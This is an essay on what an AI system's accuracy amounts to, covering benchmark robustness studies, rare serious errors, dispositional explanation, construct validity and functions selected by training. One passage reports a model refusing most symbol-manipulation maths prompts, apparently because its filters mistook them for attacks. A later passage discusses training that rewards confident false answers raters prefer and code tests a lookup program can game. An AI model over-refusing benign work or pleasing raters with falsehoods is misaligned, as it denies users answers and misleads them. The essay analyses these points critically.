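- The drop disappeared for gemma-2b when it first had to list the given quantities, so it may have had trouble keeping track of them.
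- Llama 3 8B often gave an empty answer when it had to follow a new format.
- For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

Długosz and colleagues accept that they would need to look inside the models to confirm these explanations.

Their results weaken the original conclusion but don't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. A score of 90% on 100 problems has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. Comparing matched problems can reduce this uncertainty but could still easily miss a real drop of two or three points. All 20 models were also fairly small and old. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, from October 2026, still treats the drop as an established finding.

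More recent models do better. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 27B each scored about 90% on GSM-Symbolic and similarly on GSM8K. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on original and modified versions of 1,000 problems. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the modified versions. Letting it write and run code did not make it more robust, although the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

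The modifications broke 1.8% of the problems, which is more than the net drop. If "broke" means that a correct answer became wrong, then about 0.5% must have changed in the other direction:

drop = share that went from right to wrong − share that went from wrong to right

So a model's score can stay the same while its individual answers change. Counting only some of those changes can also mislead. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of 677 pairs that changes names or rewrites "$5" as "5 dollars", and defines a "flip" as a correct answer that becomes wrong. Someone who counts only these flips may conclude that rewording lowers a model's accuracy, even if just as many wrong answers become right.

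### Scrambled text, typing errors and altered premises

When a model fails a problem whose numbers have been changed, the error may be in its reasoning or its arithmetic. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the mathematics the same and changed only the text. It altered problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, mixing two problems together or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. Where a change needed decoding, the prompt included instructions for undoing it.

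Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two smaller open-weight models. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to process most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The researchers suspect that its safety filters mistook them for attacks. Its score is therefore weak evidence of its mathematical ability, though a user with such a prompt would still get no answer.

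These tests have their own confound, because the model must decode the text before it can solve the problem. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, and few people would think to treat "problems written in columns" as a separate category. The researchers also counted answers that reached the length limit as wrong.

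One experiment removed the decoding step by putting several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. The open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, still did worse than they did on a single problem. Long prompts and answers can therefore lower accuracy even when the text is clear.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reported less favourable results for GPT-5.4 on text with typing errors. On samples of 100 questions, the model scored 90.8% on clean text in its standard mode and about the same in its "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before answering. Typing errors lowered the thinking mode's score by an average of 14.7 percentage points. Scores fell most on school mathematics problems and least on yes-or-no reading questions. A typing error in a digit could also change the problem itself, so a fair test must leave the numbers unchanged.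 The two studies used different questions and settings, but together they suggest that a model can stay accurate under one kind of disturbance and become much less accurate under another.

An older kind of test changes a premise so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In one riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son needs surgery. The surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models kept giving this answer in versions where the mother had died in the crash, or that stressed that the surgeon was male.

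Golikov and colleagues tested a milder change of this kind, giving some words the opposite of their usual meanings. All the models did fairly well, but the prompts listed the new meanings, whereas the altered riddle comes without warning.

### What a drop in accuracy shows

The partial-table adding machine's score depends on which variations are chosen. It stays at 100% on new questions from the stored pairs but falls to about 80% on questions from the whole range.

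So a drop shows that the original score does not hold for the new questions, but not whether the cause is memorised answers, larger numbers, an awkward format or a refusal. If there is no drop, the system might have a general procedure or, like the full-table machine, a table that covers all the variations.

A tester who chooses the variations also chooses a reference class. Grzankowski and colleagues raise this as a problem about memorisation. If a question was in a model's training data, a copy with new names is hardly a new question, but nobody has settled how different a question must be to count as new.

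### Does fragile performance show a lack of ability?

Some researchers argue that a model which fails on small variations never had the ability its successes suggested. Grzankowski and colleagues compare such a model to a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor may suspect that she cheated or memorised the answers. They set out the argument roughly like this:

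1. If a model has a cognitive ability, it should perform robustly on every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. It fails at a task of this kind.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They agree that failures can be evidence of this sort, but object that a capable system may fail for other reasons. For instance, a language model's trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

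Human performance also varies in odd ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Some early or small language models made the same mistake. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the surgeon riddle works similarly, because the question triggers a learned answer too quickly. People also often judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone, which is impossible, but psychologists don't conclude from this that people can't reason about probability.

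A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when a model with the ability would be less likely to fail. Suppose a model without the ability would fail a test half the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure makes the odds that the ability is missing ten times higher. If strange formatting would make even a capable model fail 40% of the time, the odds rise by only a quarter. Anyone who blames a failure on something other than a missing ability therefore needs evidence for that explanation. For example, if tokenization explains why a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the model should do better when someone writes the letters separately.

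The argument also depends on how we define the ability. A theory of belief might require discomfort at contrary evidence, or only the capacity to make simple assertions. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem, which is closely related to the generality problem. The full-table machine can add if "adding" covers only numbers up to 99, but not if it covers numbers of any length.

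None of these replies rescues an accuracy claim, since wrong answers lower a model's accuracy whatever their cause.

### Rare but serious errors

An accuracy figure treats all errors alike. In a 2020 talk, the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that this is a mistake, because an error can be so bad that we should stop regarding a system as reliable even if its success rate has barely changed. He called such errors "statistically insignificant but serious". *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates the idea with a facial recognition program that has an excellent record but identifies an innocent person as a suspect.

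Another of Durán's examples is the Ariane 5 rocket that destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its software tried to store a number representing horizontal velocity in a 16-bit format, which can't hold values above 32,767. Engineers had reused the software from the slower Ariane 4, where it had worked. Durán treats this as a statistically insignificant failure of a system with a good record. But the software would have failed on any flight that produced such a large number, so the failure was rare only if most of the flights counted were Ariane 4 flights.

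Durán argues in *Beyond transparency* (2025) that reliability is a propensity and not just a track record. He agrees that serious errors are a problem for reliabilists, but denies that one such error must always make us stop judging a system reliable. Some errors are random, such as a one-off computing fault, and he regards these as "epistemic bad luck". To identify them, he suggests running the system again under similar conditions. If the same serious error occurs twice, it is probably systematic.

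For systematic errors, his response depends on what went wrong with the reasons for trusting the system:

- **The conditions have changed.** A facial recognition program may fail when people start wearing masks. We should suspend our judgment that it is reliable until the masks come off or someone adapts the program.
- **The reasons were bad from the start.** Two researchers claimed that a network could recognise criminals from photographs of faces with about 95% accuracy. Durán objects that the score was all they had, with no theory of crime behind it. Users should abandon such reasons when better ones are available.
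- **Nobody thought to check something.** NarxCare, a program that looks for signs of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán wants experts to examine outputs like this one and overrule the program where necessary.

He admits that these measures probably don't cover every case, and he worries that Humphreys expects more than any theory can provide.

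Repeating a run is a poor test for many AI systems. A network that always gives the same output for the same input will repeat every error, so the test can reveal only faults in the computer. A language model that chooses words partly at random may not repeat an error even if it tends to make it. If the model makes a serious error in 1% of its answers to a question, the run after such an error has a 99% chance of avoiding it, in which case Durán's test would not count the error as systematic. But over 10,000 runs the model would make the error about 100 times. Measuring a tendency like this takes many more than two runs.

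Humphreys is right that accuracy leaves out something important. Suppose two facial recognition programs each make 10 errors in 1,000 cases. Each of the first program's errors leads an officer to recheck a photograph, but one of the second's sends an innocent person to prison. Anyone would prefer the first program, although both are 99% accurate. It would be clearer to report the harm the errors cause separately than to call the second program less accurate.

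A serious error can also reveal a class of cases that nobody had considered. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has pets whose prescriptions look suspicious, and a program wrongly flags all of these patients. The errors lower its overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, but its accuracy for these patients is zero. Kathryn's case matters partly because other pet owners may be in her position.

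### One figure or several

If a single figure hides so much, perhaps reliability needs several. Carina Newen, Emmanuel Müller and Albert Newen proposed six dimensions in the journal *Topoi* in November 2025. TU Dortmund's *Six Criteria for the Reliability of AI* lists them:

1. how well the system performs its core task, and whether anyone checks this
2. how transparent its processes are
3. how reliable its data and models are, and how secure against misuse
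4. whether it is physical or virtual
5. how far the user communicates with it
6. how far it can have obligations to the user

The result is a profile instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The team says current systems such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars are severely deficient in most of the six.

Only the first dimension directly measures correct outputs. An opaque system may be right as often as a transparent one, and a pocket calculator gives correct sums though it has no obligations to anyone. So the proposal is mainly about when to trust a system, and it doesn't show that accuracy has six parts.

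A model can still have an accuracy profile, with a separate figure for each kind of question. Similarly, a car that uses 5 litres per 100 kilometres on motorways and 8 in town averages 6.5 over equal distances of each, though it may never use fuel at exactly that rate. The average is a fact about the car and that mix of driving. Likewise, the 91.5% is a fact about the model and the clinic's questions, and no single feature of the model has to correspond to it. Defenders of the robust-property view can say that the underlying property is the profile, since each overall figure follows from it once someone states the mix, but defenders of the summary view can reply that the profile is only a more detailed summary.

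A single accuracy figure is more informative when the model's accuracy varies less from topic to topic. A model that was 91.5% accurate on both common and rare topics would match the first model's score in the clinic and keep that score in the hospital.

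## Whether a disposition explains correct outputs

A clinic's language model gives the right dose for a child, and a doctor asks why it got the answer right. If accuracy is a disposition to give correct outputs, the reply "because the model is accurate" only means that the model answered correctly because it is disposed to answer correctly.

Molière made fun of this kind of explanation in a play. A medical student is asked why opium puts people to sleep, and he replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep.

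### The dormitive virtue objection

In *The Material Mind*, Kistler sets out the philosophical version of the joke. Causal claims could always have turned out false, and we need observation to find out whether they are true. But we know without observation that a sleep-inducing drug induces sleep, because that is true by definition, so it seems the link can't be causal.

Kistler replies that the definition covers only what happens in ordinary circumstances. A smoker may take an antidote with her opium and stay awake, or fall asleep because she was already exhausted. "She fell asleep because of the opium's dormitive virtue" could therefore be false, so we learn something if it is true. Similarly, someone who says that a glass broke because it was fragile rules out a landmine under the carpet, which would have broken a sturdy glass too.

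This reply works for an AI system that makes mistakes. Suppose a model gets 92% of geography questions right. Any one of its correct answers might have been a guess, or a hidden person might have typed it. Someone who says that the answer was correct because the model is accurate denies both possibilities.

The reply is less convincing for a perfect system. If the carrying machine is accurate for all 10,000 pairs, then by definition it will print 85 for 27 + 58 unless something interferes, so explaining that answer by its accuracy is trivial. The explanation is less trivial for a less accurate machine, but the machine's accuracy also gives less reason to expect any particular answer. For example, the partial-table machine is 80% accurate, and we can't tell from that figure whether 27 + 58 is missing from its table.

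Kistler also thinks that a disposition word can stand in for a fuller explanation. For example, researchers have replaced the statement that morphine "has the power to dull pain" with an account of how it attaches to certain receptors in the spinal cord. The drug naloxone stops the effect by occupying the same receptors. On this view, "accurate" is a placeholder for whatever produces the correct outputs. It explains little because, like "the cause of the fire", it refers to a cause without identifying it.

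A placeholder can protect a bad theory, though. Chemists once believed that burning bodies lose mass because they release a substance called phlogiston, but weighing showed that they gain it. A defender of the theory could have said that the bodies had a power to lose mass and that something always masked it. Kistler accepts hidden powers only if we have independent evidence of what is hiding them. For example, a falling body covers less distance than the simple law predicts, but we can detect the air resistance separately. By the same standard, a developer who says that a model is accurate about geography despite its wrong answers needs independent evidence of the hidden instruction, or of whatever else is masking its accuracy.

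### Does the basis do all the causal work?

Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that dispositions cause nothing. As Kistler reports it, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every disposition has a basis, which causes the effect when the right trigger comes along.
2. The disposition is not identical to its basis.
3. Effects don't regularly have two separate and complete causes.
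4. So the disposition does not cause the effect.

They defend the second step by pointing out that one disposition can have several bases. The carrying machine and the full-table machine are equally accurate within the range, but the first uses a procedure and the second uses stored entries. If accuracy were identical to both the procedure and the entries, the procedure would be identical to the entries, which is false. They add that even a disposition with only one basis could have had a different one.

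The philosopher David Armstrong rejected the second step. He thought the brittleness of a glass is its microscopic structure, which we identify by what it does. Biologists identified genes in a similar way, by their role in heredity, before anyone knew they were stretches of DNA. Armstrong could say that the accuracy of the carrying machine is its procedure and the accuracy of the full-table machine is its table. Accuracy would then be a cause of correct outputs in both machines, but the word would name a different property in each.

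Kistler agrees with Armstrong that "dispositional" describes how we refer to a property, not a special kind of property. "This vase is fragile" implies, by the meaning of the word, that the vase would break if it fell. "This vase is made of fine clay" implies this only because of laws that somebody had to discover. For the machine, "accurate" is like "fragile", and "adds by carrying" is like "made of fine clay".

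Kistler argues that the property behind a disposition need not be microscopic. His example is the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on colour. People judge red and violet to be fairly similar, although they lie at opposite ends of the rainbow. Shepard showed that a circle can represent these judgments, while a straight line can't. Kistler takes this circular arrangement to be a real property of the person that helps cause the judgments, whether or not anyone has found the neurons responsible. An AI system could likewise have an organised set of representations that explains many of its outputs, even if researchers can't yet describe it weight by weight.

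Such a property usually explains more than one kind of behaviour. An electric charge makes an object respond to an electric field, attract an opposite charge and change course when it moves through a magnetic field. The carrying procedure explains the machine's correct sums, its success with three-digit numbers and the errors it makes when someone disconnects the carry. Accuracy doesn't predict those errors, because an equally accurate machine that used a different method would make different ones.

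### Program explanation

Jackson and Philip Pettit later argued that a property can explain an effect without causing it. Suppose a sealed flask of boiling water cracks. Particular fast-moving molecules broke the glass, but if they had not, others would have, because water at that temperature contains plenty of them. The temperature explains the crack because it ensured that some molecules would be moving fast enough to break the glass. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, since a computer program similarly ensures a result that the circuits physically produce.

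A property programs for an effect if the state that realises the property produces the effect, and any other state that could have realised it would have done so too. By this definition, 100% accuracy over the 10,000 pairs programs for the answer 85 to 27 + 58. A machine with that accuracy would print 85 whether it carried digits, looked the sum up or used a method nobody has thought of.

Accuracy passes this test too easily because the 10,000 pairs used to define it already include 27 + 58. Dormitive virtue, the power to cause sleep, passes for the same reason. The temperature of the water is a better example because nobody defines temperature by whether flasks crack.

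The partial-table machine's accuracy doesn't even program for its answer to 27 + 58, since another machine that is also 80% accurate might have a gap at that sum. Its accuracy is a much better explanation of the office's daily total of about 200 errors in 1,000 sums. Bradley's point that averages can explain such totals fits program explanation, because the total hardly depends on where the gaps are.

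Christian List and Peter Menzies prefer a stricter test, on which a property must make a difference to the effect: the effect must occur if the property is present and not occur if it is absent. Perfect accuracy fails this test for a single answer, because a machine with one wrong entry elsewhere would still print 85. Accuracy passes at least roughly for the daily total, because a machine that was 98% accurate would make about 20 errors a day instead of about 200.

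Bliss and Fernandez raise another objection in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*. They argue that program explanation works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones. A higher-level property belongs to a whole and not to its parts, as the temperature of the water does. A higher-order property is the property of having some other property that plays a certain role. Carrying belongs to the whole adding machine, so it looks like a higher-level property. Accuracy, understood as a disposition, is the property of having some property that leads to correct outputs, so it is higher-order. If the objection is sound, program explanation can show that the procedure explains correct outputs, but not that accuracy does.

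### Explanations that survive interventions

James Woodward holds that a generalisation explains a result if it would stay true under at least some interventions, meaning changes that alter one factor and affect the result only through that factor. For instance, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to how far it stretches. If someone pulls the spring further, the force rises as the rule predicts, until the metal deforms. The rule is useful within those limits even though it isn't a universal law.

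The generalisation "The machine prints the sum of the two numbers" passes Woodward's test, because when a user changes one of the numbers, the output changes as the generalisation predicts. This holds over a wider range for the carrying machine than for the full-table machine, which makes the generalisation more invariant for the carrying machine. This supports the robust-property view, because the generalisation is almost exactly what people mean when they call an adding machine accurate.

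However, the generalisation explains how the output depends on the question. It doesn't treat accuracy as a further factor that someone could change, and it is hard to see how anyone could change accuracy alone. The carrying machine can be made less accurate by disconnecting its carry, and then it prints 75 for 27 + 58. The full-table machine can be made less accurate by erasing thousands of its other entries, but it still prints 85. So the question of what a machine would have printed if it had been less accurate has no definite answer until someone says how it became less accurate, unlike the question of what the carrying machine would have printed without its carry.

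### Evans's hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans used a tiny language to show what evidence would reveal that a system has a shared procedure. The language has ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence consists of one name followed by one predicate, as in "Anna sings", so there are 100 sentences.

Evans imagined two speakers who understand the same 100 sentences, built from 20 words. One has a separate disposition for each sentence, while the other has a state for each word and combines these states. No test on the 100 sentences can distinguish the speakers, so Evans proposed comparing how they learn and what understanding they lose.

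| What happens | 100 separate dispositions | 20 shared states |
|---|---|---|
| The learner hears ten sentences that use each word once | Understands those 10 | Can work out all 100 |
| The speaker loses one disposition or state | Loses 1 sentence | Loses the 10 sentences with that word |
| A predicate changes its meaning | Has to relearn 10 sentences | Has to relearn 1 word |

The top row assumes that the learner can tell which part of a sentence names someone and which part says what they do.

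Suppose a speaker has a stroke and loses exactly the ten sentences that contain "sings". If she had a separate disposition for each of her 100 sentences and lost ten at random, the chance of losing exactly the ten that share a word would be less than one in 800 billion. States shared between sentences explain the loss far better. The evidence would be weaker if the brain stored those ten sentences side by side, because one injury could then destroy them all.

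The adding machines behave similarly. Suppose the carrying machine stores the sums of single digits, and someone erases the entry for 7 + 8. The machine can no longer correctly add any pair that has a 7 above an 8 in either column. There are 100 such pairs for the units column and 100 for the tens, and one pair (77 + 88) is in both groups, so the machine loses 199 of its 10,000 sums. The full-table machine loses one sum for each entry erased.

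### Tacit knowledge in language models

Martin Davies built on Evans's idea to define tacit knowledge of a rule, which lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A program has explicit knowledge if it looks up a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France". A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule. This condition is weak because a network that sorts cats from dogs might fit both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat", and its outputs alone may not show which feature it uses.

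Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's account to language models. He set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs have meanings.
- **Causal systematicity:** when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one internal mechanism is responsible for all of them. Davies calls it a causal common factor.
- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs that share the pattern also share some physical feature that brings the common mechanism into play.

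A network might complete both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". If it has tacit knowledge of the tower's location, one mechanism produces both answers. If it has only memorised the sentences, a separate mechanism produces each answer. An intervention can distinguish these cases, because changing the mechanism behind one answer should change the other only if both answers depend on it.

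Davies himself thought neural networks would fail the last condition. A network represents a word by a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no exact feature that could engage a common mechanism. Budding answers that the patterns only need to be similar. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists, so the model can process them in similar ways.

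Her main evidence comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the network's activity until it gave the wrong answer, then restored one part at a time to see which parts brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers, where they then altered the weights to change a single fact. After they edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it also gave the new location when they reworded the question, and wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same.

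Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to rewordings, and some changed unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method may not show where the network stores a fact. An edit might also override the original answers at a point that all the rewordings pass through. The rewordings would then share a route, but the original answers could still have come from several separate stores.

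Even if Budding is right, a causal common factor is not the same as accuracy. The edited model still produces its sentences about the tower through a common mechanism, and that mechanism now makes them all wrong. Budding also discusses an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark on the photographs, much as the wolf classifier relied on snow.

The common factors in this experiment are also narrow. The factor for the Eiffel Tower explains why rewording a question about it makes no difference to the answer. A model that stored each capital separately would need about 200 such factors for the world's countries, and no single factor would explain why it is right about nearly every country. In Evans's terms, the model would have far fewer states than sentences, but no state involved in every answer. Interpretability research would have to determine how widely real networks share mechanisms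 across answers.

### What a benchmark score measures

Testers face the same problem when they infer a capability from a score. Psychologists call something they can't measure directly, such as reasoning ability, a construct. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what construct validity requires.

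On Borsboom's causal account, which Stanford AIMS Lab adopts, a real construct must cause the differences in scores. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a nomological account, which defines a construct by its place in a network of lawful relations to other constructs and to test results. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed an inferential account, on which the evidence has to support the conclusions people draw from a score and how they use it.

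Freiesleben favours the nomological account. He thinks the causal one demands too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Defenders of the causal account can cite mechanisms found inside models, but he replies that these mostly concern narrow matters such as addition or facts about Paris. Defenders might instead say that the capability is the behaviour itself. But then it can't cause the behaviour, and one kind of behaviour, such as success at reasoning tasks, doesn't cause another. That leaves only a pattern of correlations, which the nomological account already describes.

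He proposes that testers draw up the network before they write a benchmark. They could start from a well-supported theory of human abilities, in which reasoning is a weighted combination of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism. The theory predicts that reasoning scores will rise with working memory but be largely independent of emotional intelligence. Testers can then check whether the scores of many language models fit these predictions.

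*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues similarly that showing a model can solve mathematical problems is not enough to justify treating "mathematical reasoning" as a capability in its own right. Scores on different mathematics benchmarks should also correlate with one another, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish them from scores on tests of other things.

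If the scores don't fit the network, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong. For example, some studies suggest that language models reason well but have poor working memory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. But he accepts that a theory of human abilities may not suit language models and that testers may have to revise it, which would also change what they mean by "reasoning".

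Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Suppose a factory makes lookup machines, and the expensive ones store more sums and more products than the cheap ones. Scores on addition and multiplication will correlate strongly across the machines, but no machine contains anything that helps with both. The common cause of both scores is the factory's budget for each machine. Language models could show a similar pattern if the larger ones had simply learned more of everything.

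Freiesleben can accept the example, because he claims only that a shared causal structure should produce correlations, so a failure to find them is evidence against such a structure. Where there is no such structure, he thinks a good fit with the network still gives some justification for describing models in psychological terms.

He complains that the inferential account offers little help in saying what the construct is. But the accounts can work together. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that an inferential approach can draw on a nomological network or a causal model when a conclusion needs one.

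The causal account supports the strongest version of the robust-property view, on which something real in the system causes its correct outputs. Interventions and the patterns of learning and loss that Evans described could establish this, but correlations between scores can't. The nomological account supports a weaker version, on which accuracy is part of a stable pattern that extends to untried questions and need not have a single basis. The factory's machines fit this weaker version.

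The inferential account has the weakest requirement. An office may rely on the full-table machine's perfect score if it has good evidence that the machine will also get tomorrow's two-digit sums right. The office doesn't need to know whether the machine carries digits. Even supporters of the looser summary view can accept this.

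## Accuracy as a function

With its carry disconnected, the carrying machine is disposed to print 75 for 27 + 58, just as it was disposed to print 85 before. A list of its dispositions gives no reason to call either one a fault. An engineer would still say the machine is broken, because its purpose is to add. Accuracy might therefore be a function, something the system is meant to achieve, as a heart is meant to pump blood.

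### Causal-role and selected functions

The philosopher Robert Cummins held that a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity of the whole system. This is called its causal-role function. In the carrying machine, for example, the carry contributes to the capacity to add. Researchers can discover causal-role functions by examining a system as it is now, without knowing where it came from.

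On Cummins's definition, a part's function depends on which capacity we want to explain. The heart contributes to the circulation of blood, and its sound contributes to a doctor's ability to diagnose heart disease. A language model can produce correct answers and convincing false ones, and the same weights may contribute to both. The definition gives us no reason to favour the first capacity. It also leaves little room for failure. If an adding machine's carry mechanism is disconnected, it contributes nothing to addition, so it seems to have lost its function rather than to be failing at it. We could compare the machine with intact ones of the same design, but then we would need a reason to treat those as the standard.

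Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others use a trait's history to set the standard for whether it is working properly. Its selected function is the effect for which evolution, learning or training kept it. People have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because those hearts made a noise. A damaged heart has the same ancestry as a healthy one, so its function is still to pump blood, and failing to do so is a malfunction.

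A system can therefore have the function of being accurate and still be wrong most of the time. Few sperm cells fertilise an egg, although selection favoured them for doing so. Selection can also favour frequent errors. Suppose developers train a cancer screening program with a penalty of 100 for each missed cancer and 1 for each false alarm. The program minimises its expected penalty by raising the alarm whenever the probability of cancer is above 1/101, or about 1%. Among patients with a 2% risk, 98% of its alarms will be false, even though it is doing what training selected it to do.

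### Task functions

Not every effect that keeps a thing in existence is its function. Larry Wright proposed that an effect is a thing's function if that effect explains why the thing is there. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, repeats a standard counterexample of a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it. Leaking fits Wright's formula, but it isn't the hose's function.

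Shea builds a narrower account from two ideas:

- An outcome is robust if the system produces it from varied inputs and in varied external conditions that affect whether it can succeed.
- An outcome is stabilised if the system produces it now partly because of what the same outcome did in the past. It must have contributed to the evolutionary success of such systems, to the system's learning or, in an organism, to its survival.

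A task function is an outcome that is both robust and stabilised. Shea also counts robust outcomes that people designed a system to produce, but he sets these aside when he explains where representation comes from, because they depend on what the designers intended.

He illustrates the account with a simple device that moves along a track towards a power source. Say that the power source is at position 10. One internal register, r, varies with the device's position, and another, t, holds a fixed number. The difference

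δ = t − r

sets the speed of the wheels. With t at 10 and the device at position 4, δ is 6 and the device moves forward. At position 10, δ is 0 and it stops. If someone pushes it away, it comes back, so reaching 10 is a robust outcome. Suppose also that t kept changing at random until the device happened to recharge, which fixed t at 10. The device now goes to 10 because going there once recharged it, so the outcome is stabilised too.

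The device finds its power source because r matches its position, δ matches the distance left to travel, and the wheels respond to δ. For Shea, this makes r and δ representations of position and distance, because an internal state gets its content by helping to explain success at the task. If a fault makes r read 2 too high, the device stops at 8, where there is no power, and the misrepresentation explains the failure.

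### A network that reads scans

Take a network that reads chest scans and outputs "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". We can check whether correct diagnosis is one of its task functions by going through Shea's conditions in order.

1. The network must diagnose correctly from many different scans, and for different patients, scanners and hospitals. The Covid program that relied on the space above patients' shoulders would do badly here.
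2. Something must have stabilised this outcome. During training, outputs far from the label generally led to larger changes in the weights than outputs close to it. Shea allows for learning from near misses and from bad results, so training of this kind can qualify.
3. For an internal state to represent pneumonia, it must also stand in a useful relation to the disease, such as a correlation, and that relation must help to explain the correct diagnoses. Researchers would have to look inside the network to check this.

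If a copying error later damages the weights, the network still has its function but fails to perform it. A network that never learned to read scans doesn't have that function, even if its developers hoped it would, because it never robustly produced correct diagnoses. On this account, a system must have had some past success to have a task function, but it need not be reliable now.

The second condition raises a difficulty, because training compares outputs with labels and not with patients' lungs. If the radiologist who supplied the labels always mistook a certain harmless scar for pneumonia, training would have taught the network the same mistake. It would then be unclear whether training had stabilised correct diagnosis or agreement with the radiologist.

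Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Shea takes the relevant outcome to be catching food, because food helped earlier frogs survive. The label played the same role in the network's training, so agreement with the radiologist is the better candidate for the network's relevant outcome. Correct diagnosis is a candidate only to the extent that the disease explains the labels, as it does for patients without the scar.

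In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) doubts that the facts alone can settle what an internal state represents. The frog's state correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with food, and the frog exploits all three correlations. Shea prefers the correlation with food because it explains most directly how frogs get fed. Egan replies that the preference for direct explanations is the theorist's, not the frog's. In her view, the correlations explain the frog's success, and "this state represents food" is only a convenient gloss on them. Shea answers that anyone who accepts the correlations and their role has accepted everything he means by representation, but Egan denies that the disagreement is only about a word.

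A defender of the summary view could say that "accurate" is a convenient gloss too. But Egan assumes that the frog's task is to get food, whereas a trained network's task is in doubt.

### What training selects for

Most chatbots go through several kinds of training. The first is next-word prediction, in which a program adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word (strictly, the next token) of a text more probable. Later, people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and that network's predictions serve as a reward. Developers may also reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as the correct solution to a sum or code that passes a set of tests.

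One example shows how all three can diverge from truth. Williams (2025) discusses next-word prediction in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* by imagining that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. People still write "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", so "Warsaw" remains the successful prediction even though it is now false. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise observe that training on next-word prediction puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth.

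Human approval is better in one respect. Raters who judge whether answers are honest and helpful will reject some false answers because they are false, so Williams concludes that giving true answers can become one of the model's tasks. But raters who missed the news about Kraków will reject the true answer, and on obscure questions raters may not know which answer is true. If 60% of them prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, training will favour the false one.

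A checking program usually needs an answer key. If someone compiled the key before the move, the program will mark "Kraków" wrong, however good the model's evidence. For sums, the program can work out the answer itself, so it rewards the true answer, though it rewards a lucky guess as much as a careful calculation. Tests of computer code are less dependable. If a developer asks a model to write an adding program and tests it only on the 8,000 stored pairs, a program that works like the partial-table machine will pass every test.

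A system can succeed by the standard of its training and fail by another. Shea describes a rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Pressing the lever becomes a task function through learning, although it doesn't help the rat survive or breed. A model that learned to please its raters with false answers would be in a similar position. Developers often combine several rewards, so a chatbot may have several conflicting functions, and accuracy may be only one of them.

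### Why the answers are often true anyway

Language models usually get capitals right, even without a direct reward for truth about capitals. Nobody fully understands how, but a model that answers without writing out any reasoning probably has not weighed the evidence. A plausible explanation is that it draws on what people wrote in relevant training texts, and that later training gives more influence to the kinds of source that led to truthful answers. People also rely on what others have written, and most who can state Fermat's Last Theorem have never checked the proof.

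A model that combines many texts does more than repeat one author, because some of the texts' errors cancel out. Suppose 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Combining texts therefore helps only if the writers tend to be right, and it helps less if they copied one another's mistakes.

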